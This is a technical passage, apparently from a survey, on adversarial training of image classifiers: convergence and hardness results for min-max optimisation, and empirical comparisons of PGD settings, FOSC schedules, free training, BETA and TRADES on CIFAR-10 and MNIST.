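The old attack and a new one agree as long as every weight keeps its sign. Once a weight wᵢ crosses zero, the old attack raises the margin by ε|wᵢ|, whereas a new one would lower it by ε|wᵢ|, so using the old attack overestimates the margin by 2ε|wᵢ|. Further steps against the old attack make the crossed weights larger in magnitude, which increases the overestimate.

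Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack before every weight update, so the non-convergence theorem does not apply to it directly. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes both players find their optimum in every round, which may not hold with PGD and SGD. The mechanism is still relevant to methods that reuse attacks, and it also applies to a single update with a learning rate large enough to change the sign of many weights.

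### Linear models on separable data

Small steps also have an advantage in theorems about linearly separable data. Let γ be the largest distance that a separating linear boundary can keep from every training input. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* assumes that an attack can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, where ε is smaller than γ, so some linear classifier withstands every allowed attack on the training set.

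*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* first considers a trainer who, in each round, picks any classifier that fits the training data and every adversarial example so far. In the worst case, even with only two training points, the number of rounds before the boundary is a given distance from the data grows exponentially with the number of input features. High-dimensional space has exponentially many well-separated directions, so the trainer can keep finding new classifiers that fit all the old attacks and still pass close to the data. Always choosing the boundary furthest from the data would avoid the problem, but fitting the examples doesn't require that choice.

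Gradient steps need far fewer rounds. The simplest proof uses a version of the perceptron, an early learning rule that changes the weights only when the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and the weights start at zero. Whenever an attack succeeds on an input x, the rule adds yx − εw/‖w‖ to the weights. Each update increases the weights' component along the best direction by at least γ − ε. It increases their squared length by at most (1 + ε)². After T updates, the component is at least T(γ − ε) and the length is at most √T(1 + ε). A component cannot be longer than the whole vector, so

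T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

For γ = 0.5 and an attack budget of ε = 0.25, training stops after at most 25 updates, and no allowed attack on the training inputs can then succeed. This bound goes to infinity as ε approaches γ. For logistic loss, the worst-case loss after t gradient steps falls roughly as (ln t)²/t. A similar result holds for SGD if the trainer averages the weights over the run.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that adversarial training with a Euclidean budget below γ approaches the classifier whose boundary is furthest from the data, which is also the most robust to Euclidean perturbations. Standard training approaches the same classifier, but much more slowly. Its error in direction falls as 1/log T, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, say from 1,000 to 1,000,000.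 With adversarial training and a budget chosen to suit the length of the run, the error falls roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many steps.

These guarantees do not cover the synthetic data that Balcan and colleagues used, where no linear classifier withstands every attack because the robust feature is wrong for 30% of inputs and the attacker can reverse the other features. Li and colleagues show that when the attack budget exceeds γ, the worst-case loss has a finite minimiser, as it would with an explicit penalty on the weights.

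### The difficulty of finding a local equilibrium

Even a local min-max point, where neither player can gain much by a small move, is hard to find for a general smooth loss. Complexity theorists describe this difficulty using a class of problems called PPAD.

PPAD is based on a puzzle called End-of-the-Line. The puzzle uses a graph in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, you have to find another node where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because your line has another end. But the number of nodes may be exponentially large, and you have only a short program that computes the neighbours of any node you ask about, so following the line could take exponentially long.

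A problem is in PPAD if one can efficiently translate it into this puzzle. It is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is in PPAD and is also PPAD-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in PPAD, and nobody has found such an algorithm.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding local min-max points is PPAD-hard, but their construction let one player's choice restrict what the other could choose. Adversarial training has no such link, since the perturbation budget is the same whatever the weights are. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extends the hardness result to problems without this link. It proves PPAD-hardness over a hypercube, where every variable has its own fixed range, as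 each pixel does under a per-pixel budget. The proof builds a loss function from two PPAD-hard problems so that any local min-max point solves at least one of them.

Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, show that even with one variable per player, the problem is at least as hard as everything in CLS, a smaller class that includes finding stationary points by gradient descent. They also prove that any deterministic method that relies on evaluating the loss and its gradient may need ten times as many evaluations to become a hundred times more accurate. For such methods, the number of evaluations therefore can't always grow only with the number of correct digits.

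Ordinary minimisation is easier because a small enough gradient step lowers the loss, so the weights cannot return to an earlier position. In a min-max game, the attacker's step raises the loss again, and there may be no quantity that falls at every step. Daskalakis and colleagues show that gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of evaluations proportional to 1/accuracy. Finding a local min-max point under constraints that link the two players' variables can take a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables.

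These hardness results don't determine whether a particular training run will succeed. A hardness proof needs only some loss functions to be difficult, and researchers construct them for that purpose. A developer is training one architecture on one dataset, and the resulting loss function may not be among the difficult ones. Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is also NP-hard, yet SGD routinely trains large networks to a low loss.

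The theorems also concern equilibria, whereas adversarial training needs weights with a low worst-case loss. Such weights can exist without an equilibrium, as with the loss (θ − δ)². If the attacker could solve the inner maximisation every time, the trainer could use methods for which Jin and colleagues prove efficiency guarantees, but in practice PGD does not reliably find the maximum.

### How quickly the attacker must respond

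Some results assume that the inner problem is easier and ask how fast the attacker must move. A loss that Jin and colleagues use as an illustration shows why speed matters:

−θ² + 5θδ − δ²

For a given θ, the attacker's best response is δ = 2.5θ, which makes the worst-case loss 5.25θ². The sequential solution is therefore θ = 0. If the attacker and trainer take simultaneous gradient steps, both with a learning rate of 0.1, they spiral away from this solution by about 10% per step. With the trainer's rate lowered to 0.025 and the attacker's unchanged, they spiral in by about 5% per step.

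Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, works out how large this difference in speed must be for a wide class of losses. The method under study is stochastic gradient descent ascent, in which both players take noisy gradient steps and the attacker's are larger by a fixed ratio. The loss must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality in the perturbation:

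½‖∇_δ L‖² ≥ μ · (highest loss − current loss)

The gradient can then vanish only at the highest loss, so the attacker cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Let κ be the maximum rate at which the gradients change, divided by μ. Ha proves that the ratio of the attacker's step size to the trainer's must be at least of order κ². With a smaller ratio, the method can fail to find a stationary point of the worst-case loss even without noise.

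Tuning the step sizes cannot remove the cost either. To bring the gradient of the worst-case loss down to length s when the gradient noise has variance σ², the number of steps grows as

κ²/s² + κ⁴σ²/s⁴

An existing alternative, Smoothed-AGDA, keeps the weights close to a slowly moving average of their past values and needs about κ/s² + κ²σ²/s⁴ steps. For κ = 10, its noise term is about a hundred times smaller than that of plain alternating updates.

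PGD training also gives the attacker an advantage by taking several attack steps for each weight step. Ha notes that earlier researchers proved this is enough to find an approximate stationary point under the PŁ inequality. However, a deep network violates the inequality if its loss has even one local maximum below the highest for some input. Ha's attacker also has no perturbation budget. The theorem supports the idea that attacks must keep up with the weights, but we can't use it to calculate how many PGD steps a real network needs.

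### Very wide networks

The strongest convergence results for neural networks do not address whether training reaches an equilibrium. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study networks so wide that each weight needs to move only slightly during training. Near their random starting weights, these networks are almost linear in the weights, so the loss on any fixed set of perturbed inputs is almost convex.

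Gao and colleagues then apply a result from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function in every round and an opponent may choose it. If the functions are convex, gradient descent does nearly as well on average as the best single choice in hindsight. In adversarial training, each round's attack supplies the loss function. Over T rounds with weights θ₁, …, θ_T, this gives

average over t of L_attack(θₜ) ≤ L_worst(θ*) + a small error

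The left-hand side is the loss under the attack the trainer used, and the right-hand side is the worst-case loss of θ*, the best weights near the starting point. The argument works for any attack, even one that changes abruptly with the weights, because the online-learning result holds however the opponent chooses.

Proving that training reaches a low loss also requires proving that a robust network exists near the starting point. Gao and colleagues' proof of this requires the network's width to grow exponentially with the number of input features. For ReLU networks, they also add a step that developers do not use, which projects the weights back towards their starting values.

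Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed both requirements for two-layer networks. They assume that the training inputs are far enough apart relative to a Euclidean perturbation budget. They build a robust classifier from functions that are each close to 1 near one training input and close to 0 near the others, and show that a network of polynomial width can approximate it without moving far from its starting weights. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, they found that all but perhaps a very small fraction were well separated from the rest of the training set.

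The required widths are still far from realistic. Gao and colleagues' first theorem requires a width of at least order H¹⁶/e⁷ for H layers and an error of e, ignoring other factors. For ten layers and an error of 0.1, that is about 10²³. Some extra capacity seems unavoidable, since Gao and colleagues also prove that fitting n inputs robustly takes a richer class of models than fitting them without an attacker.

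The guarantee applies to the average or best round, so the final weights may be worse. It covers only the training inputs and the attack used in training. A network that masks its gradients from a weak attack would satisfy the guarantee but remain vulnerable to a stronger attack.

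## How accurately must the inner maximisation be solved?

The guarantee for very wide networks holds for weak attacks as well as strong ones, so developers can't use it to decide how strong an attack they need. Experiments on small images give a rough guide, with robust accuracy rising steeply between two and about ten PGD steps and then levelling off, as long as the steps are large enough to move a pixel across the perturbation budget.

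### The restart experiment

Mądry and colleagues were confident in PGD because 100,000 restarts per image ended at similar losses. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising and found no outliers on networks with either standard or adversarial training. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher maxima.

Random restarts can still miss a rare, higher peak in the loss. Suppose PGD reaches such a peak only from starting points in a region that spans 99% of the allowed range of every pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so the region fills 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the allowed volume, and all 100,000 starts would almost certainly miss it. Such misses seem to have had little effect on the robust accuracy reported for the CIFAR-10 network of 2017, since AutoAttack later measured a value less than two percentage points below the 20-step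 PGD result.

The experiment also used trained networks, whereas training needs an adequate attack at every stage. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) plotted the loss around an image after the first and tenth epochs (passes through the training data). The surface was steeper after the tenth, and two-step PGD failed to find a strong adversarial example there.

### Measuring how far an attack has got

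The loss that an attack reaches is a poor measure of its quality, because the highest possible loss differs from image to image. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) instead. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current perturbation δ, then

FOSC(δ) = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ) · g

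This is the further rise in the loss that a straight-line approximation at δ predicts for the best move within the budget. Under a per-pixel budget, the best δ′ sets every pixel to ε · sign(gᵢ), which gives

FOSC(δ) = ε Σ|gᵢ| − Σ gᵢδᵢ

Take two pixels with ε = 0.2, g = (3, −1) and δ = (0.2, 0.1). The first pixel's perturbation is already at the correct limit, so it contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The second pixel's perturbation should be −0.2 but is 0.1, so it contributes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The FOSC is the sum of these contributions, 0.3.

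The FOSC is never negative. It is zero when each pixel either has zero gradient or has moved as far as allowed in the direction of its gradient. For a linear classifier, FGSM reaches an FOSC of zero in one step. Wang and colleagues sorted PGD examples from CIFAR-10 into 20 groups by FOSC and found that as FOSC decreased, the network's accuracy fell and its loss rose, both roughly linearly.

But a FOSC of zero does not mean that the attack has found the highest loss. Liang and colleagues give an example with one weight θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1:

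L(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)²

At θ = 1, the loss reaches its maximum of 1 at δ = 1. The loss is zero for every δ from −1 to 0, so an attack that starts there has a FOSC of zero and does not move. The weight gradient is also zero at those points, so training stops even though the worst-case loss is still 1.

Wang and colleagues could prove convergence only by excluding such cases. They use the single-peak condition from the earlier result on safe learning rates, with μ again the minimum rate of downward curvature. If every attack ends with a FOSC of at most c, then over T updates

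average of E‖gradient of the worst-case loss‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θδ² c/μ

Here σ² is the variance of the minibatch gradients, Δ is how far the initial worst-case loss is above its minimum, and L and L_θδ are the same limits on gradient changes as in the earlier result. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second. The second term arises because a perturbation with a FOSC of c can be up to √(c/μ) from the peak, which causes an error of up to L_θδ√(c/μ) in the weight gradient. Halving this bound requires a FOSC one quarter as large.

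Deep networks do not satisfy the single-peak condition, so for them the bound is only a guide to how errors in the attack might affect the weights.

### Weak attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues tracked the FOSC during 120 epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10. It was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, which means that PGD came closer to a stationary point early in training than later. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, final robustness improved and the later PGD attacks converged better, with the share of examples with a FOSC below 0.1 rising from under 30% to over 35%. They suggested that very hard examples early in training may interfere with learning useful features.

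This led them to a schedule, dynamic adversarial training, that sets a FOSC target for each epoch. The target starts at 0.5, falls linearly to zero at epoch 100 and stays there. PGD stops perturbing an image once its FOSC is below the target. On an eight-layer network, the schedule raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.02% to 42.40%. Under C&W, an attack that maximises a different loss, accuracy rose less, from 36.33% to 37.26%. On the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 48.70% under PGD-20 and from 46.8% to 47.27% under C&W.

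An older schedule that only increased the number of PGD steps barely improved robustness to PGD-20 on either network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the same number of steps producing widely varying FOSC values on different images.

Ye and colleagues also increase the number of steps over time, but they shrink the steps to match. In epoch t of T, their method, Amata, uses

Kₜ = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T steps, each of size τ/Kₜ

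On CIFAR-10, the attack begins with two steps of 10/255 and approaches ten steps of 2/255, with the number of steps times the step size fixed at τ = 20/255.

They justify the schedule with a loss that they can analyse exactly:

L(θ, δ) = θ²/2 − (δ − θ)²/(θ² + 1)

The attacker's objective peaks at δ = θ, where its curvature is 2/(θ² + 1). As training lowers θ from 3 to 0, this curvature grows from 0.2 to 2. Plain gradient ascent overshoots the peak by more at each step if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the largest safe step size falls from 10 to 1. The attacker therefore needs smaller steps, and more of them to cover the same distance. Ye and colleagues solved for the best schedule when every step is penalised, and their schedule also increases the number of steps as training proceeds.

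They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, running each for 100 epochs on the same hardware.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 1.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 6.4 |
| FOSC schedule | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 7.3 |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 4.0 |

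Amata matched ten-step PGD in about 62% of the time. This is close to the expected ratio, since an average of six attack steps and one weight update takes seven gradient computations instead of eleven. The FOSC schedule did less well here than in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, gaining 0.4 points under PGD-20 and losing 4 under C&W. Good evidence therefore shows that weak early attacks save time without reducing robustness, but the evidence that they increase robustness is mixed. Using weak attacks throughout training does reduce robustness, as the result for two-step PGD shows, and training on one-step attacks for too long can destroy it altogether.

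### Number of steps

A pixel's perturbation that starts at −ε may have to reach +ε, a distance of 2ε. With steps of ε/6, this takes twelve steps in the same direction. Wang and colleagues kept that step size and trained networks with between 10 and 40 steps. The networks were about equally robust, so quadrupling the attack's computation added little or no robustness.

On MNIST, Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect. Robust accuracy was 68.07% after training with ten attack steps, 85.23% with 20 and 90.56% with 40. Yet Wang and colleagues, also on MNIST, reached 90.62% under PGD-20 with only ten attack steps in training, each of size ε/4. The networks differed, but how far the attacks could move an input may explain more of the discrepancy. Ten steps of ε/4 cover 2.5 times ε. Mądry and colleagues had used steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with a budget ε of 0.3. If Ye and colleagues kept that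 step size, their ten steps covered only a third of ε, so the attack could not use most of its budget.

Extra attack steps also have a diminishing effect on a finished network. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 65.51% after one step, 46.74% after three, 43.84% after five and 43.19% after seven.

These averages don't show that the number of steps an attack needs varies from image to image. Liang and colleagues found this variation, and found that even 500 steps can be too few on CIFAR-10. This probably matters more for testing than for training, because a test should count every image that an attacker could make the model misclassify, while training averages over a minibatch and attacks the same image again in the next epoch.

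### Step size

With the number of steps fixed at 20, Wang and colleagues varied the step size from ε down to ε/8. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and steps of ε/8 the least robust. The losses on the training attacks were almost the same for all the step sizes, so monitoring the loss would not have exposed the difference in robustness. The FOSC values did differ, and were closer to zero for the better step sizes.

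A fixed step size can't suit every image and every stage of an attack. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, tested a line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. They trained one MNIST network with ordinary ten-step PGD and another with the line search, then attacked each network with both methods.

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD with line search |
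|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.33% | 86.09% |
| PGD with line search | 88.71% | 88.00% |

The better attack gained 1.4 to 1.9 points, but Xiong and Hsieh judged it impractical for training because each trial step requires calculating the loss again. They replaced it with a small neural network that uses the gradients so far to choose how to change each pixel. The network has 120 parameters and is trained alongside the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the most successful of five attacks from 40.75% to 42.89% for one architecture and from 45.13% to 45.98% for a wider one. Training took about twice as long per epoch.

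### Random starts

PGD with a random start can reach a different maximum each time it attacks an image. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per minibatch, because the image gets a new starting point in the next epoch anyway. For instance, in the flat example from Liang and colleagues, half of all random starts leave the attack stuck, and the weight does not change while it is stuck. But the chance of starting in the flat half ten epochs in a row is 1 in 1,024.

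A test attack has these repeated chances only if the evaluator adds restarts. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20. Using 100 steps with one start lowered it only to 91.8%. Restarts lowered accuracy even though they reached similar losses, presumably because a small difference in loss can change the prediction for an image near the boundary between two classes.

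### The sign or the gradient itself

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every pixel by the same amount regardless of how strongly that pixel affects the loss. The raw gradient keeps that information, but Yang and colleagues found that it makes a weaker attack if nothing else changes. After seven steps, the network's accuracy was 44.54% with the raw gradient and 43.19% with the sign. With the sign, 86.9% of pixels had reached the limit of the budget, compared with 59.1% for the raw gradient.

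Clipping causes part of the problem. Suppose the limit is 8 and the first raw step changes a pixel by +20. PGD clips the change to 8. If the next step is −5, the change drops to 3, even though the two raw steps add up to +15. Yang and colleagues therefore keep an unclipped running total and clip only the copy at which they compute the gradient. In this example, the total goes from 20 to 15, so the clipped change stays at 8. Their attack lowered accuracy to 42.88%, slightly lower than sign-based PGD did, with the same amount of computation.

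They also trained networks with both attacks and tested them with ten-step PGD.

| Network and training steps | Trained with signed steps | Trained with unclipped gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 5 | 29.32% | 44.67% |
| Residual network, 10 | 38.15% | 47.16% |
| Wide residual network, 5 | 37.86% | 52.15% |
| Wide residual network, 10 | 48.33% | 52.19% |
| Plain convolutional network, 5 | 26.00% | 42.76% |
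| Plain convolutional network, 10 | 41.35% | 43.03% |

Going from five attack steps to ten improved PGD training by 9 to 15 points and training with unclipped gradients by less than 3, which is consistent with the unclipped attack getting near its maximum in fewer steps. However, gains of up to 17 points over PGD training are hard to explain when the two attacks differ by only 0.3 points against a fixed network. The PGD results are also low compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reached under a 20-step test attack after training a wide residual network with seven steps. Some of the gain may therefore come from poorly chosen settings for the PGD runs, and a test with AutoAttack would be needed to rule out gradient masking.

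### The size of the budget

All these choices matter more when ε is larger. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction s = sign(g), the change in the loss is approximately

ε Σ|gᵢ| + ½ ε² s·Hs

where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. Doubling ε doubles the first term and quadruples the second. FGSM takes only the first into account, so its error grows faster than the effect it estimates. Mądry and colleagues noticed that with a small budget FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, but that with a large one, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

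With multi-step attacks, too, the choice of method matters more at larger perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues found that signed and raw gradients were about equally effective at ε = 4/255, but on one robust network the signed attack was stronger by 1.3 percentage points at 8/255 and by 4.9 at 16/255. The FOSC schedule's advantage over ordinary PGD training shrank when Wang and colleagues lowered the training budget from 8/255 to 2/255.

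### Free adversarial training

Instead of taking fewer attack steps, a developer can make each step do two jobs. Shafahi and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 as free adversarial training. A backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, can supply the gradients for the weights and the input together. As *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes the method, it trains on each minibatch m times in a row:

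1. Run one backward pass on the perturbed inputs x + δ to get both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ and clip the result to the budget.

The next minibatch begins with the δ left over from the last one. Training with seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations per weight update, and free training needs one. To keep total compute equal to standard training's, the developer divides the number of epochs by m. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used free training for its adversarially trained models, and *SORA* (2026) included it as a baseline with m = 8 and ten epochs, so each image contributed to 80 updates.

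The perturbation δ is always out of date because its latest step used the weights from before the update. If a pixel's perturbation is at +ε and its gradient changes sign, the next repetition moves it only to 0, and it needs another to reach −ε. On the first repetition of each batch, δ comes from different images, which affects one update in eight when each batch is repeated m = 8 times.

Old perturbations remain useful because the weights change only a little between updates. Shafahi and colleagues found that the signs of successive input gradients were almost identical after three repetitions. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) offers a related explanation: adversarial examples for one version of a network often work on later versions too. Its method goes further by reusing an image's perturbation from one epoch to the next. In the linear game,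 repeated weight steps caused a problem because the attack stayed fixed. Free training also avoids the worst of this problem because it adjusts δ after every step.

According to *SORA*, the practice of carrying δ over to the next minibatch derives from universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different images. A test by Shafahi and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that the leftover δ acts mainly as a random start. With m = 2, resetting δ to zero for each minibatch led to gradient masking, and the network kept only 3.72% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Resetting δ to a random value worked about as well as carrying it over.

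Shafahi and colleagues found little or no loss of robustness from using old perturbations. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, free training with m = 8 gave 25.7% accuracy under PGD-20 with ten restarts, compared with 22.6% for training with seven-step PGD. But *Fast is better than free* notes that free training still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while standard training took minutes.

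Free training can also start with a weaker attack. Ye and colleagues raised m from 2 to 4 while training on ImageNet and halved the attack's step size over the same period. The model reached 30% robust accuracy in 948 minutes, compared with 1,318 minutes when m was 4 throughout. After full training, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 31.0% with the schedule and 31.3% without it.

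## Is the attack maximising the right loss?

A more accurate search for the highest loss helps only if a high loss goes with a wrong prediction. The developer cares about classification error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot use this error directly because it is flat except where it jumps. The trainer and the attacker therefore both use a smooth substitute, or surrogate, usually cross-entropy, which suits the trainer better than the attacker.

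### An upper bound on the error

The cross-entropy of an input is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the model misclassifies the input, another class has at least as high a probability, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. If training lowers the average loss on some perturbed inputs to 0.1, the model misclassifies at most about 14% of them. But raising the loss doesn't guarantee that an attack causes more errors, because the bound can rise while the error rate stays at zero.

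*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) makes this argument. In a version of its example, the first of four classes is correct, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations.

| Perturbation | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49, 0.51, 0, 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |
| B | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.35 | Correct |

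An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks B, which causes no error, and misses the error at A. The mismatch can be larger with more classes. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over 100 classes has a loss of about 4.6 even if it narrowly favours the correct one, while a model that splits its probability almost evenly between two classes and narrowly favours the wrong one has a loss of about 0.7.

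The loss can mislead the attacker only when it is between ln 2 and ln K, where K is the number of classes. A loss above ln K means that p is below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. A loss below ln 2 means that p is above 1/2, so the prediction is right. For ten classes, the range is 0.69 to 2.30. For two classes it disappears, so the two-class linear examples in earlier sections did not have this problem.

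Robey and colleagues also show that an attack can maximise the cross-entropy exactly and still miss a misclassified input within its reach. They use a linear model with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At x = (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy, 0.97, is at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the model still predicts the correct class. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower loss, 0.92, but raises the third score to 0.57 and lowers the first to 0.43, so the model predicts the wrong class.

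They conclude that the surrogate removes all guarantees of robustness. This is too strong if the attacker finds the exact maximum, because a worst-case loss below 0.69 then still proves that no allowed perturbation can fool the model. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) more cautiously describes the usual objective as an upper bound on the robust error that may be loose. The practical harm arises when the worst-case loss is above 0.69, because the trainer may then update on a harmless perturbation and leave a harmful one alone.

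### Different objectives for the two players

Robey and colleagues propose to keep cross-entropy for the trainer and give the attacker another objective. For each wrong class j, let

Mⱼ(δ) = score of class j − score of the correct class, both at x + δ

A positive Mⱼ means that class j beats the correct class. The two problems are then

trainer: min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ\*, y) ]

attacker: δ\* = the δ in S that makes the largest Mⱼ(δ) as high as possible

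This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the trainer minimises a different quantity from the one the attacker maximises. If the highest Mⱼ is positive, δ\* is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within the budget. In the four-class example, the highest Mⱼ is +0.04 for A and −0.04 for B, so the attacker now picks A.

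Cross-entropy can be written with the same quantities, as

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(Mⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes

It therefore sums the contributions from all the wrong classes, whereas the new objective depends only on the largest. Perturbation B has a high loss because three wrong classes are all close to having the highest score. *MMA Training* (2018) makes the related point that maximising cross-entropy gives the same perturbation as maximising a softened version of the margin.

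The attack that follows from this formulation is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". Training with it works as follows.

1. For an input x, start a separate perturbation δⱼ for each wrong class j.
2. Compute the gradient of Mⱼ with respect to δⱼ, and move δⱼ to raise Mⱼ. Any standard gradient optimiser will do.
3. Project each δⱼ back into the budget and the valid range of pixel values. Repeat from the second line for the chosen number of steps.
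4. Compare the final values of Mⱼ, and keep the perturbation with the highest.
5. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on that perturbed input.

BETA needs more gradient computations as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-10, ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes plus one weight update take 91 gradient computations, compared with 11 for training with ten-step PGD. With 100 classes, BETA would take 991.

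In tests of nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time, and adjusts its step size by AutoAttack's method, did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine. Evaluators therefore already had a good remedy for the surrogate problem, and the newer proposal was to use such an attack in training.

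### Best and last checkpoints

Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested two checkpoints from each run. The "best" checkpoint did best on held-out images, and the "last" is from the end of training. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training attack | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
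| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

When both methods use ten steps, their best checkpoints differ little, with PGD training slightly ahead. BETA's main advantage is that it avoids robust overfitting, a late drop in test robustness that was almost seven points for PGD training. Saving the best checkpoint also avoids most of that drop and takes far less computation.

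The size of the late fall in accuracy is uncertain. PGD training lost 6.8 points between checkpoints under PGD-10 but only 1.7 under APGD. The last PGD-trained network was also more accurate under APGD than under PGD-10, which is odd because APGD is normally the stronger attack. BETA with 20 steps has the best results in the table, but its lead over PGD training shrinks from 3.2 points under PGD-10 to 0.9 under APGD, and its attack took twice as many steps for each class.

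Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the surrogate loss. Their experiment is consistent with this, but BETA also changes how much computation goes into each attack and which perturbations the network trains on. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), still leaves an analysis of BETA's convergence and data requirements to future work.

### TRADES

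Zhang, Xing and colleagues had already changed the objective in another way. They divide the robust error into two parts. Natural error comes from inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error comes from inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the prediction. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

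Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the input x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pₖ(x) ln(pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + δ)), measures how much the attack changes these probabilities and is zero if they do not change.

Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a probability of 0.8 on the original image and 0.4 on the perturbed one. The first term is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and the KL divergence is 0.33. The total loss is 0.56 with β = 1 and 2.23 with β = 6, and in the latter case the second term contributes nine-tenths of it. A larger β gives stable predictions more weight relative to correct ones. With an extremely large β, a model that gives the same answer for every input could do well on this loss.

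Zhang and colleagues measured how β affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. As β rose from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 44.68% and then to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and then to 81.72%.

The attack in TRADES searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, regardless of whether the original prediction was correct, so it does not use the label. The divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions is at its minimum when δ = 0, where its gradient is zero, so the search must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

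### MART

*Robust Alignment* (2026) repeats the objection that TRADES pulls the outputs for the original and perturbed images together even when the model misclassifies the original. Wang, Zou and colleagues studied what such images contribute in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, then picked the 13% of training images that it got wrong without an attack and an equal number that it got right. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of these groups differently each time.

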